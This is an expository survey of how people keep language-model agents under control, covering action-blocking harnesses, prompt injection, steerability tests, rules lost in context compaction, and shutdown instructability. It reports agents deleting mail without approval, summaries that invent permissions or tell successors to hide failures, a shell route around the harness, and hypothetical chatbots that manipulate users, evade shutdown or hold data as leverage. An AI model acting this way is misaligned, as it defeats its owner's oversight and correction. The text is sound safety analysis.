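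Tong and Cai study a supervisor that can force events but cannot observe all of them. To isolate the problem, they remove its power to block events. Suppose the harness can see that a job is running on the mailbox, but not whether the job is deleting mail without approval or copying it to a new provider. The harness has to kill the job if it is deleting mail, but the owner wants it to finish if it is copying. Because the harness cannot distinguish the two cases, it has to respond the same way to both, so it either permits a violation or cuts off an acceptable run.

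Tong and Cai call a boundary $K$ *forcing consistent* if, for each observation the supervisor might make, one set of forcible events is right for all the traces that could have produced it. They prove that a supervisor achieving exactly $K$ exists if and only if $K$ is forcing consistent. The union of two forcing-consistent boundaries may not be forcing consistent, so there is generally no single best supervisor. Their intersection can fail too, even when the supervisor sees everything. If one boundary requires the supervisor to force $f_1$ and the other requires $f_2$ at the same point, no event satisfies both.

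### How well the theory fits language-model agents

A language model proposes actions of its own accord and a harness can refuse them, which is very nearly the arrangement that Ramadge and Wonham described in the classical theory. Critics have long objected that the theory assumes a plant that generates events spontaneously, whereas most real machines wait for commands. Reniers and Cai quote this objection as one reason why engineers have made limited use of the theory, but it has less force for AI agents.

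In the classical theory, a blocked event doesn't happen, but an agent whose action is blocked receives an error message and tries again. Each attempt requires another run of the model. Gu and Zhu show that the supervisor that blocks as little as possible can therefore hinder an agent more than a stricter one.

Their example translates easily to the inbox. At the start, the agent opens a stranger's message with probability $a$, and otherwise writes its list and finishes. The message contains planted instructions. Once the agent has opened it, each proposal is a forbidden request to forward mail with probability $b$, and otherwise the agent writes its list. A permissive supervisor lets the agent open the message and refuses only the forwarding. A strict one refuses to let the agent open the message. On average, a run takes this many model calls:

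$$\text{permissive: } 1+\frac{a}{1-b},\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.99$, the permissive supervisor needs 51 calls and the strict one needs 2. With $a=0.99$ and $b=0.01$, the permissive one needs 2 and the strict one needs 100. Both supervisors are safe in both cases, so an operator who misjudges the probabilities wastes calls, but the agent still stays within the boundary. The formulas assume that after a refusal the agent draws its next proposal from the same probabilities, but Gu and Zhu admit that a real model may not do this.

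They tested their harness on the release agent with 10,000 simulated runs at each of several rates of prompt injection. The harness never allowed a deployment without approval, and every run completed its task. A filter that tried to recognise malicious requests let through unapproved deployments in about 15% of runs even when there were no attacks, because the agent sometimes asked to deploy too early. The simulation shows that the harness enforces the approval requirement even when the agent makes requests it shouldn't. But the agent was played by a script, so the results are not evidence of how a language model would behave after a refusal.

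### When the model of the plant is wrong

The theorems concern a mathematical model of the plant. For a guarantee to carry over to the running system, Gu and Zhu require four things, and they show with examples that none is dispensable:

- The model must start in the state that the system is really in. A harness that starts with an approval nobody gave can allow an unauthorised action.
- Each real step must correspond to the right event. If the harness takes a request to delete the live database for a request to delete the test copy, its check is worthless.
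- The forbidden states in the model must cover everything that is actually unsafe. Someone who forgets to forbid credential leaks gets no protection from them.
- Nothing may bypass the harness. Every consequential action must pass the check, and every relevant outside event must reach the harness in time. An incident that nobody reports will not stop a release.

Gu and Zhu think that mistakes are most likely in the part of the harness that translates requests into events. This translation is fairly easy for the five-tool inbox agent. For example, "Delete message 12" is a single request with a fixed meaning.

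Blocking a forbidden action becomes very hard when the agent has a command shell. The harness receives a line of text, and the same deletion might appear as a plain command, inside a script that the agent wrote an hour earlier, or as a connection to the mail server that doesn't contain the word "delete". If the shell can reach the mail server with the owner's password, the agent can bypass the harness completely. *Tether* (2026) compares the same rule for different kinds of tool. The rule forbids the agent to upload a file that it copied from a confidential one and has not rewritten since. The rule can be stated exactly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but with a general shell it only approximates what its author meant.

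A browser causes similar trouble even if nothing bypasses the harness. An agent using the mail provider's website creates a forwarding rule by clicking "Save" on a settings page. The harness can block any click, but to identify the one that creates a rule, it has to interpret the page, which the provider may redesign at any time. On an unfamiliar website, the operator may not know which uncontrollable events can follow a click, such as a subscription that renews itself. In practice, this means the boundary is not observable, and nobody can write down $L$ with confidence.

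Engineers can sometimes learn a model of the plant, the system being controlled, instead of writing one in advance. In *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, Dai, Benini and colleagues (2017) adapted a learning algorithm to build supervisors for robots whose behaviour nobody had modelled, and demonstrated it with three robots. But their method assumes each robot has a finite number of states and a finite list of events. No such list exists for a command shell, and the behaviour that matters most for safety may be too rare to learn from experience.

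Blocking actions is also less reliable when a rule depends on what an action contains. Gu and Zhu's net records which actions happen, in what order and how often, but not whether a permitted reply contains a secret. They leave that to a separate check, which they don't analyse. Ray gives the example of a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. A program can look up the recipient, but deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement, and the judge, usually another model, makes mistakes, so it can't guarantee that the rule is followed. Once the judge is as good as its information allows, the operator can make it miss fewer violations only by letting it block more legitimate messages.

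For an agent that needs a shell, the most promising approach is to put the shell on a sealed machine and give the agent typed tools, such as "send this file to this address", as the only way out. The supervisor checks only what leaves the machine and ignores what happens inside. If the seal holds, the operator can write a short, correct list of the events to model, because nothing that happens inside the machine can break a boundary that concerns only the outside.

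## Whether instructions reliably steer a model

A harness can stop an inbox agent from deleting a message, but it can't make the agent write a useful list of suggestions. For that, the owner relies on her instructions. Control in this second sense means using instructions to get a model to produce a chosen result, and a model is *steerable* if this works reliably. Researchers in this area also call such a model "controllable", whereas in supervisory control theory that term describes a boundary.

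### Reachable sets and controllability

A group based mainly at Apple has given this idea an exact form. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a conversation with a model as a control system. The model starts from a context $x_0$, the user supplies inputs from a set $\mathcal U$, and a measurement turns each output into a value $y$, such as the length of a list. The *reachable set* after $t$ turns contains every value that some inputs produce:

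$$\mathcal R(x_0,\mathcal U,t)=\{y:\ \text{some }u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in\mathcal U\text{ lead from }x_0\text{ to }y_t=y\}.$$

The model is *controllable* on a set of values $\mathcal Y'$ if, for some $t$, $\mathcal R(x_0,\mathcal U,t)=\mathcal Y'$ for every starting context $x_0$.

Suppose the owner can ask for one to ten suggestions. At the start of a run, the agent lists as many as she asks for. After reading 400 messages, it never lists more than six, however she words the request. Ten is reachable from the first context but not from the second, so the agent isn't controllable over the whole range.

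Nobody can calculate a reachable set from a model's weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. The tester draws $m$ random instructions, tries each from the same starting context and notes which values come up. Values on a continuous scale, such as formality, go into $N$ bins. The tester wants to find every bin that turns up with probability $p$ or more. A given bin of this kind stays empty in all $m$ runs with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping that below $\delta$, and requiring at least one run per bin, gives

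$$m\ \ge\ \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

For ten list lengths with $p=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, the fraction is $\log(0.005)/\log(0.95)\approx103.3$, so 104 runs are enough. The bound holds regardless of how the model works. If no list of nine appears in those runs, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty instructions of the kind she tried would produce one, though some other instruction still might.

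Controllability requires repeating this from $k$ random starting contexts and keeping only the values that came up from all of them. Let $\alpha$ be the share of contexts from which a value may be unreachable, $\epsilon$ the error allowed in the final set, and $\delta_C$ the chance of exceeding it. Then

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and the other two at 0.05, the tester needs 57 contexts. She also needs more runs from each, because a 5% chance of error in each of the 57 contexts would leave her with almost no overall confidence. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.001 requires 180 runs per context, or 10,260 in all, and gives her an overall confidence of about 90%.

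### How controllable the tested models were

Cheng and colleagues tested this on simple tasks with three small language models, giving each model up to five turns to get a task right. After every wrong answer, the user gave feedback, for example that the text was too formal. The table shows how much of the requested range each model could reach from at least 90% of starting contexts when the first request included five worked examples.

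| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, from 0 to 1 | not all | all | all |
| Average word length, from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Length of a string, from 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| An even or an odd number | not all | all | not all |

Qwen3-4B performed perfectly on one task and failed almost completely on another, so success on one task is little evidence of success on the next. None of the three models covered the whole range of formality without the worked examples. They also tended to overshoot when the user gave them both the score they had produced and the score the user wanted.

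The definition of controllability requires that some input can produce each value, but not that requesting a value produces it. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, could produce every level of colour saturation, yet the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1. They met the definition even though a user couldn't have steered them. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure how closely outputs follow requests. In the formality task, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking at random.

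These models are far smaller than the ones behind current agents, and controllability improved with size across the Qwen family. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their guarantees don't carry over to a new set of instructions, contexts or measurements. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a leading model in 2026. Agents still need to be tested from many contexts, because an agent's context changes at every step.

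### What some prompt can achieve

Earlier research examined whether any prompt could produce a given output. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a meaning as a class of sentences that count as equivalent. They argue mathematically that a "well-trained" chatbot can reach any meaning, though perhaps with small probability, and that under further conditions a user can steer it to any meaning almost certainly. The argument covers only sentences that a person could have said and would understand, and it applies to current models only if they meet the conditions for being well trained.

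Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, object that this leaves out gibberish, which a real user can type. In experiments on three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they used an optimisation algorithm to search for a short prompt that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make the model continue the passage with a chosen token. With prompts of at most ten tokens, the algorithm succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model had ranked most likely. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

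The experiment tested one token at a time, using models that always chose the most likely token. It also proves only that a suitable prompt exists. An owner doesn't run an optimisation algorithm before asking for suggestions, so she needs to know whether an ordinary sentence will work.

### Steerable models and bounded ones

An owner who wants to steer an agent needs her ordinary instruction to work in nearly every context. If she also wants to keep the agent within a boundary, no input in any context can be allowed to lead it outside. She therefore wants a wide reachable set for steering the agent but a narrow one for containing it.

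Because of prompt injection, a model that its user can steer easily may be just as easy to steer for a stranger whose email it reads. Soatto and colleagues had already concluded that a skilled adversary could steer a controllable bot anywhere. They suggested that designers change how the bot picks its words to keep it from reaching undesirable states. An agent's harness can do something similar by letting the model request any action but carrying out only a narrow range of them.

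Sampling suits the owner's question about steering much better than her question about boundaries. Cheng and colleagues propose sorting outputs into two bins, "safe" and "unsafe", when finer bins would need too many runs. With the same $p$ and $\delta$ as before, 72 runs are then enough. If all 72 outputs are safe, unsafe outputs are probably rare among instructions of the kind the tester tried. Like any random test, this gives no protection against an attacker who searches for a rare instruction that produces an unsafe output, as Bhargava's algorithm did.

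### Instructions late in a long conversation

An instruction given at the start of a run must keep working as the context grows. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, using style rules from real users, such as "Don't use any pronouns." Across 11 models, obedience to a single rule from the first message fell by 26% on average by the last turn. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the user added the three rules one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with one rule but 40% when rules accumulated. Whenever the user replaced a rule with a new one, obedience returned to its early level, so the models had not simply become worse at following rules.

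Models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models read eight formatting rules in a file and then investigate a fictional server fault, with descriptions of 20 irrelevant tools added to lengthen the context. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number that another rule required. Two of the other three models with detailed data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. One possible reason is that each answer containing the incident number reinforces that rule, while leaving out bullet points adds no such cue to the context. The final request was for a long report, which also makes bullet points more likely. Whether compliance with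 a rule such as "never delete without approval" would decline in the same way remains untested.

An operator who checks only that the agent still does what it is required to do could easily miss this. Gamage found that repeating the rules in time restored compliance.

### What a summary leaves out

In these conversations the rule was normally still in the context, but compaction can remove it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that an agent has to write its summary without information about what will come up later, and that each new summary starts from the previous one, so lost information doesn't come back by itself.

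*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied leading models of early 2026 on programming tasks that take hours. One task was to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original's code. Although the models were explicitly asked to include constraints when summarizing the work so far, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Some of the rise may reflect which models produced the most summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 and left out all three in 80% of its summaries.

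In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so forgetting a rule doesn't by itself explain breaking it. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have less reason to write it down.

They also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, in which the next summary kept 81% of the users' requirements. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can rediscover what it is building by looking at its files, but an instruction to leave the invoice code alone may exist only in the conversation. Because agents can recover the task this way, compaction barely affected the scores of the two models with the largest contexts, so a good score is no evidence that an agent still has its rules.

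Wang and colleagues found far heavier losses. The methods they tested kept 17% of users' conditions on average, and two kept almost none. Their tests mostly used smaller models, and many of the test contexts joined separate conversations on similar topics, so the figure from real sessions is probably closer to what a programmer would see. Summaries were somewhat more likely to keep a condition that came late in the conversation, or that the user had repeated or marked as important.

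Even a condition that stays in the context may not be enough. In their reconstruction of Yue's case, restating her condition in the first message after compaction only reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 in 100 to 13. Errors in the summary may explain some of the remaining deletions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail, so the restated condition contradicted the task. An agent's drive to finish can also lead it to break rules. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that a tendency to persist raised violations from 29.2% to 58.3% on long tasks that were impossible without breaking a documented rule.

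### What a summary adds

A summary can also contain permissions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared agents' summaries with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. In new tests on two small open models, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained an invented restriction, while 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively, contained an invented permission. These are minimum figures because only summaries that a program had flagged were read closely.

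In one case, Ben Mehta had approved a renaming and then withdrawn his approval, but the summary recorded that he had approved it on one condition. When Chu restarted the agent from the same point, it went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence in the summary with neutral filler, it did so in none. Across 120 such runs from various cases, the replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7, although a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Chu had not planned the pooled comparison in advance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

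The model can therefore also steer the agent through the summary it writes, which its successor reads as its own notes. Chu also cites reports from OpenAI of summaries written during training that contained instructions for the next instance to hide failures or make up missing data.

Invented restrictions were easier to reduce. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the agents' standing instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one explaining where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction then fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The agents asked for approvals they really needed about as often as before.

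### Keeping instructions out of the summary

The simplest protection is to keep the instruction in full. The harness in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word after each compaction and adds the summary as a separate message. This would have preserved Yue's condition if she had typed it in the original prompt, but it does not protect conditions an owner adds later.

Wang and colleagues add a second, small model that reads only the user's messages, copies any lasting condition into a register, and attaches the register to every summary. The register kept over 90% of conditions in all three main settings. In multiple-choice tests of what the main model would do next, it raised obedience from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

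Their extractor adds each new condition to the end of the list. If an owner later lifts a condition or withdraws an approval, the register has to show which of her sentences still apply. Otherwise the agent could act on an approval she has withdrawn, as it did with Ben Mehta's.

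## When an operator is in control of an agent

An agent can follow instructions well for weeks and then stop following them, so somebody has to notice and step in. Roughly, an operator is in control of an agent when she can set its goal, monitor its progress, and correct or stop it in time. Researchers have made this idea more precise in three ways, based on achieving goals, on shutting the agent down, and on who is responsible for what it does. These accounts agree about many cases but disagree about some ordinary ones.

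### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. Winning the lottery doesn't count either, because the winner couldn't have done it reliably. The reliability required depends on the goal and on who sets it. Engineers might require a machine to work 95% of the time, for example, while other goals have no numerical threshold.

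This definition doesn't require control *over* anything in particular. A delivery company is in control if its parcels arrive on time, even though it doesn't decide how each driver brakes or carries a parcel to the door. In the same way, the owner of an inbox agent could be in control without choosing, or even knowing, each of its actions.

Chin and colleagues list four conditions for being in control, which for the inbox owner come to this:

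- She can set goals and change them. If sorting by sender turns out to be useless, she can have the agent sort by project instead.
- She has a working *control loop*, which repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do about it and intervenes.
- Her means of responding are varied enough to cope with what might go wrong, which is called *requisite variety*.
- The goals of the parts serve the goal of the whole. If the agent aims for an empty inbox and she wants to find her mail again, the two goals will conflict sooner or later.

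The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published the idea of requisite variety in 1956. To keep a room at a steady temperature, a heating system needs enough power for a blizzard as well as for a mild day. It also has to react often enough, because a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would fail however powerful the heater was.

A simple version of Ashby's law is a matter of counting. Suppose that $D$ different disturbances can occur, that the system has $R$ different responses, and that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. At least one response then has to serve for $D/R$ or more of the disturbances, so

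$$\text{number of different outcomes}\ \ge\ \frac{D}{R}.$$

If the temperature outside can take six values and the heater has three settings, the room will end up at two or more temperatures. Keeping it at one temperature takes six settings. An owner who can only leave her agent running or kill it has two settings. Those might be enough to prevent further deletions, but not to make the agent archive the newsletters and leave the invoices where they are.

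Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only the second counts towards requisite variety. An owner who has a stop button but is never willing to press it is no better off than an owner without one. They also point out that variety and alignment often conflict. An agent that may only archive newsletters can't mishandle an invoice, but it also can't help when a thousand spam messages arrive overnight.

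Control in this sense is relative to a goal. Someone can be in control of one goal and not of another, even if one is a step towards the other. Control is also never absolute, because every control loop has faults and no system has a response to everything that might happen.

### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) concentrates on one correction, the request to shut down. An agent that pursues a goal is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so a capable agent may have an incentive to avoid being switched off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent without this problem *corrigible*. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability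 to correct it, including when it creates other agents.

Carey and Everitt turn this description into a formal property called *shutdown instructability*. Their running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot could undermine its user's control by steering the conversation so that she never asks it to stop, or by opening a new chat window after she does.

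Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. $H=0$ means that the human requests shutdown, and $S=0$ means that the agent really has shut down, along with any agents it has started. $U$ measures how well things turn out for the human, with 0 as a neutral level, and $U_{S=0}$ is how well they would have turned out if the agent had shut down. The agent is shutdown instructable if

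$$\begin{aligned}
\text{obedience:}\quad & P^{\pi}(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1,\\
\text{vigilance:}\quad & P^{\pi}(C=0)=1,\\
\text{caution:}\quad & \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\ \ge\ 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The expression $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ means that the request is fixed at "shut down", whatever the human would otherwise have asked. An obedient agent therefore has to obey even requests that she would never make in practice. $C=0$ means that the human is *vigilant*. When she has information $i$, this requires

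$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid i]<\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid i]\ \Rightarrow\ H=0.$$

The operator asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue is worse on average than shutting it down, given what she knows. She may also ask at other times. Caution means that shutdown would not, on average, leave her below the neutral level.

To see why all three conditions matter, suppose that talking with the chatbot is worth 1 to half of its users and −2 to the other half, that stopping is worth 0, and that users know which half they are in.

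| What the chatbot does | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Cautious | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks honestly and stops when asked | yes | yes | yes | $1/2$ |
| Charms everyone into staying, but would stop if asked | yes | no | yes | $-1/2$ |
| Opens a new window when asked to stop | no | yes | yes | $-1/2$ |
| Holds the only copy of users' photos, whose loss on shutdown would cost 3 | yes | yes | no | $-1/2$ |

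With the honest chatbot, half of the users gain 1 and the other half leave without losing anything. Each of the other chatbots breaks just one condition, and all of its users stay. In the last case the users are vigilant, but none of them asks to stop, since losing their photos would be worse for them than an unwelcome conversation.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent is always beneficial, meaning that $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\ge 0$. The argument runs roughly as follows:

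1. Suppose that in some situation that can arise, letting the agent continue is worse for the human, on average, than shutting it down.
2. She is vigilant, so she requests shutdown in that situation.
3. The agent is obedient, so it shuts down.
4. What happens is then exactly what happens under shutdown, which can't be worse than itself. So no situation like the one in step 1 can arise.
5. The agent therefore does at least as well as shutdown in every situation, and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$.
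6. By caution, the right-hand side is at least 0, so the left-hand side is too.

Shutdown instructability is a joint property of the agent and the human, because it depends on the human's vigilance. The same inbox agent could have it with an owner who reads her notifications but not with one who has muted them, so a laboratory can't establish it for every customer by testing the agent alone. An owner could always be vigilant by requesting shutdown constantly, but she would get no work out of the agent. She has to stop it less often when she knows more about what it is going to do.

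Unlike corrigibility, which is partly about what an agent is trying to do, shutdown instructability depends only on the agent's behaviour and its consequences. This makes it easier to test, but it also allows manipulation unrelated to shutdown. In an example from Carey and Everitt, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human has no need to stop it as long as letting it continue does more good than harm.

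The definition is also hard to use for building an agent. Vigilance and caution both depend on $U$, the human's true values, and a developer who had those written down could build an agent to maximise them. Carey and Everitt concede this and suggest methods that might come close to meeting the definition without full knowledge of $U$, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans. None of the earlier training methods they examine guarantees the property. One of them, *utility indifference*, gives the agent a compensating reward when someone asks it to stop, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid the request. But such an agent may still start other agents that nobody can stop.

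"Shut down" needs a definition, because simply switching an agent off is dangerous if it runs an electricity network and useless if it has already handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt suggest that a proper shutdown should end the agent's influence on the world and return control to the user responsibly.

### Meaningful human control

The third account began with concerns about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term *meaningful human control* in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. One concern was a *responsibility gap*. If a weapon chooses its own targets and kills civilians, nobody may have had enough control over the decision to be responsible for it.

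Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that putting a person "in the loop" doesn't solve this. A person whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to control anything. Someone with more influence may still not understand what the system can really do, or may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances. They propose two necessary conditions instead, which they adapt from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions:

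- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature and not with the humidity. An inbox agent that keeps a message because the owner will need it tracks one of her reasons. An agent that keeps messages because they are long tracks their length, even if she often needs the long ones. For tracing, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that the person at the end of the chain has a proper moral and technical understanding of the system, so signing a form would not be enough.

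They derive four properties that engineers could aim for:

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, and the AI stays within it. This extends the list of conditions in which a machine is designed to work by adding what it ought to do there. A hammer can injure someone, but that use lies outside its moral domain.
2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A crash becomes likely if the driver thinks the car is steering and the car's software has left the steering to the driver.
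3. The people responsible have the ability and authority to control the system. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have authority over, or have authority over more than they are able to control.
4. Every action of the AI is linked to human decisions in both directions. People who make morally significant decisions about the system know that they are responsible for them, and anyone investigating an outcome can readily find the decisions that led to it.

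The third property is the most useful for judging an operator, because it explains how someone can have full authority but no control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say on whom to hire but only approves a program's recommendations.

There is little evidence for the four properties. An interdisciplinary group developed them through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with two imagined scenarios, a self-driving car and a hiring program. No one has yet shown that systems with these properties do less harm. The account is also vague about whose reasons count when the people involved disagree, and its proponents accept that the limits of the moral domain will stay blurred. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no generally accepted definition.

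### Four operators

Consider first an owner who can stop her agent at once but can't see what it does. By the definition of Chin and colleagues, she is not in control, because a loop without sensing is no loop. In terms of meaningful human control, she has authority without ability. But she can still satisfy the formula for vigilance. Suppose that in 98 runs out of 100 the agent does a job worth 1, that in the other two it loses mail, which costs 20, and that stopping is worth 0. Letting the agent run is worth, on average,

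$$0.98\times 1-0.02\times 20=0.58.$$

Since every run looks the same to her, she can be vigilant without ever asking for shutdown. If the agent is also obedient and cautious, it is shutdown instructable with this owner, although she wouldn't ask for shutdown in either disaster. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but this agent seems to do that. Their theorem still holds, because it concerns only the average. If the loss were 60 instead of 20, the average would be $-0.22$, and a vigilant owner would have to stop every run.

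An owner who sees everything may still be too slow to stop the agent. If it deletes one message a second and she takes a minute and a half to read, understand and respond, 90 messages are gone before it stops. Chin and colleagues would describe this as a lack of variety in time, like that of the thermostat that measures once a year. Under shutdown instructability, the fault depends on where the delay occurs. If she takes too long to ask the agent to stop, she isn't vigilant. If she asks promptly but the request waits in a queue, as Yue's messages to her agent may have done, the agent isn't obedient. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that alerts its driver at the last second, when the driver still has full authority over the steering but no longer has the ability to use it.

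Slowing the agent down, or keeping deleted mail in the trash for 30 days, would give this owner control that she lacked, without any change to her or the model. Telling her to pay closer attention would not help much.

A third owner relies on what the agent tells her. Her sensing then depends on the very thing she wants to sense. The agent doesn't have to be deceptive for this to go wrong, as Chu's example of a summary with an approval that had been withdrawn showed. How much a report is worth depends on how often it leaves out the harm. Take the agent that does a job worth 1 in 98 runs and loses mail at a cost of 60 in the other two, and suppose that it reports one of those two losses in time for the owner to prevent it. It then reports that all is well in 99 runs, and letting it continue in those runs is worth

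$$\frac{98\times 1-1\times 60}{99}\approx 0.38$$

on average. An owner who could see nothing would have had to stop this agent every time, so even an unreliable report helps. But the calculation requires knowing that the agent reports half of its losses, and she can't learn that from the reports. Someone has to compare them with an independent record, such as the mail server's log. Without that comparison, she also lacks the understanding that tracing requires.

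The last owner approves every step. Her agent asks fifty times for permission to forward an order confirmation to an outside bookkeeper, each time for a different customer. She has no objection to any single confirmation, but together they make up her company's customer list, which she would never have sent. By Chin and colleagues' definition, she is in control of each forwarded message but not of what outsiders learn about her customers. The formula for vigilance also takes into account what the agent will do later. If this agent always forwards all fifty, and the loss of the list outweighs the bookkeeper's convenience, a vigilant owner would have stopped it at the first request.

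Her case is difficult for any account based on responsibility. The outcome is easy to trace to her because she gave all fifty approvals, but she never understood what she was approving. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against making people scapegoats in this way, and their version of tracing avoids it by requiring understanding. The original condition, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state it in their summary, requires only that the outcome can be traced to somebody. A harness that showed the owner a running total would protect her better, as would a single decision at the start, such as "no more than five confirmations a month".

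### Where the accounts disagree

One disagreement, illustrated by the owner who can't see her agent, is whether a good average is enough. Another is whether a person is in control if she gets what she wants without being obeyed. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask. Users who dislike the conversation ask to continue, and the chatbot shuts down. With the values in the table above, this chatbot is worth $1/2$ on average, as much as the honest one. It also tracks its users' reasons in a sense, because its behaviour varies with what they want. But it is not obedient, so it is not shutdown instructable.

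Obedience matters even when everyone is content, because people can change their minds. For a user who comes to want nothing except to be obeyed, this chatbot is worse than no chatbot. Carey and Everitt prove more generally that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it would still do at least as well as shutdown after any change in the person's wishes and behaviour that leaves her vigilance intact. Chin and colleagues include the ability to change goals in their definition for a similar reason. Someone who can achieve only the goals she started with is in control only until she wants something else.

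The accounts also differ about who has to be in control. Suppose an owner can't stop her agent, but the company that makes it can, and its engineers understand the agent well and accept responsibility for it. The agent might then be under meaningful human control, since the conditions allow the relevant human to be a designer, but it isn't shutdown instructable with respect to the owner. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, explains that "meaningful human control" is meant to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. Giving the user a way to stop the agent is a different aim, and an operator who is about to hand over her mailbox probably needs both.

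The definition of loss of control affects what counts as an accident. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes its approach from safety-critical engineering, where control has been lost once a system operates outside its safety constraints. On that criterion alone, an owner who can't see her agent hasn't lost control until it violates a constraint. The paper also quotes two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report adds the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. Yue's inbox agent arguably met the first definition for a few minutes, but it never met the second, because she could still run to the computer.

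### Whether more control is better, or possible at all

All of this assumes that control is worth having. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, observes that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell treat having as much control over AI as possible as good and losing it as bad. Self-control is usually a virtue, but some forms of control are wrong, such as slavery, which is complete control over another person. Nyholm is mainly concerned with humanoid robots, and his objection hardly applies to the owner of an inbox agent unless the agent has interests that her control could harm. Chin and colleagues report a reply by Vacek, who thinks that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable.

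More control can also be a mistake for practical reasons. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's *control paradox*, in which tighter control in one place tends to go with less control elsewhere. A manager who dictates every step to a researcher may prevent the discovery she hired him to make. The owner who approved fifty separate messages had more control over the details than most people would want, and reviewing them took up the attention she needed to keep track of the total.

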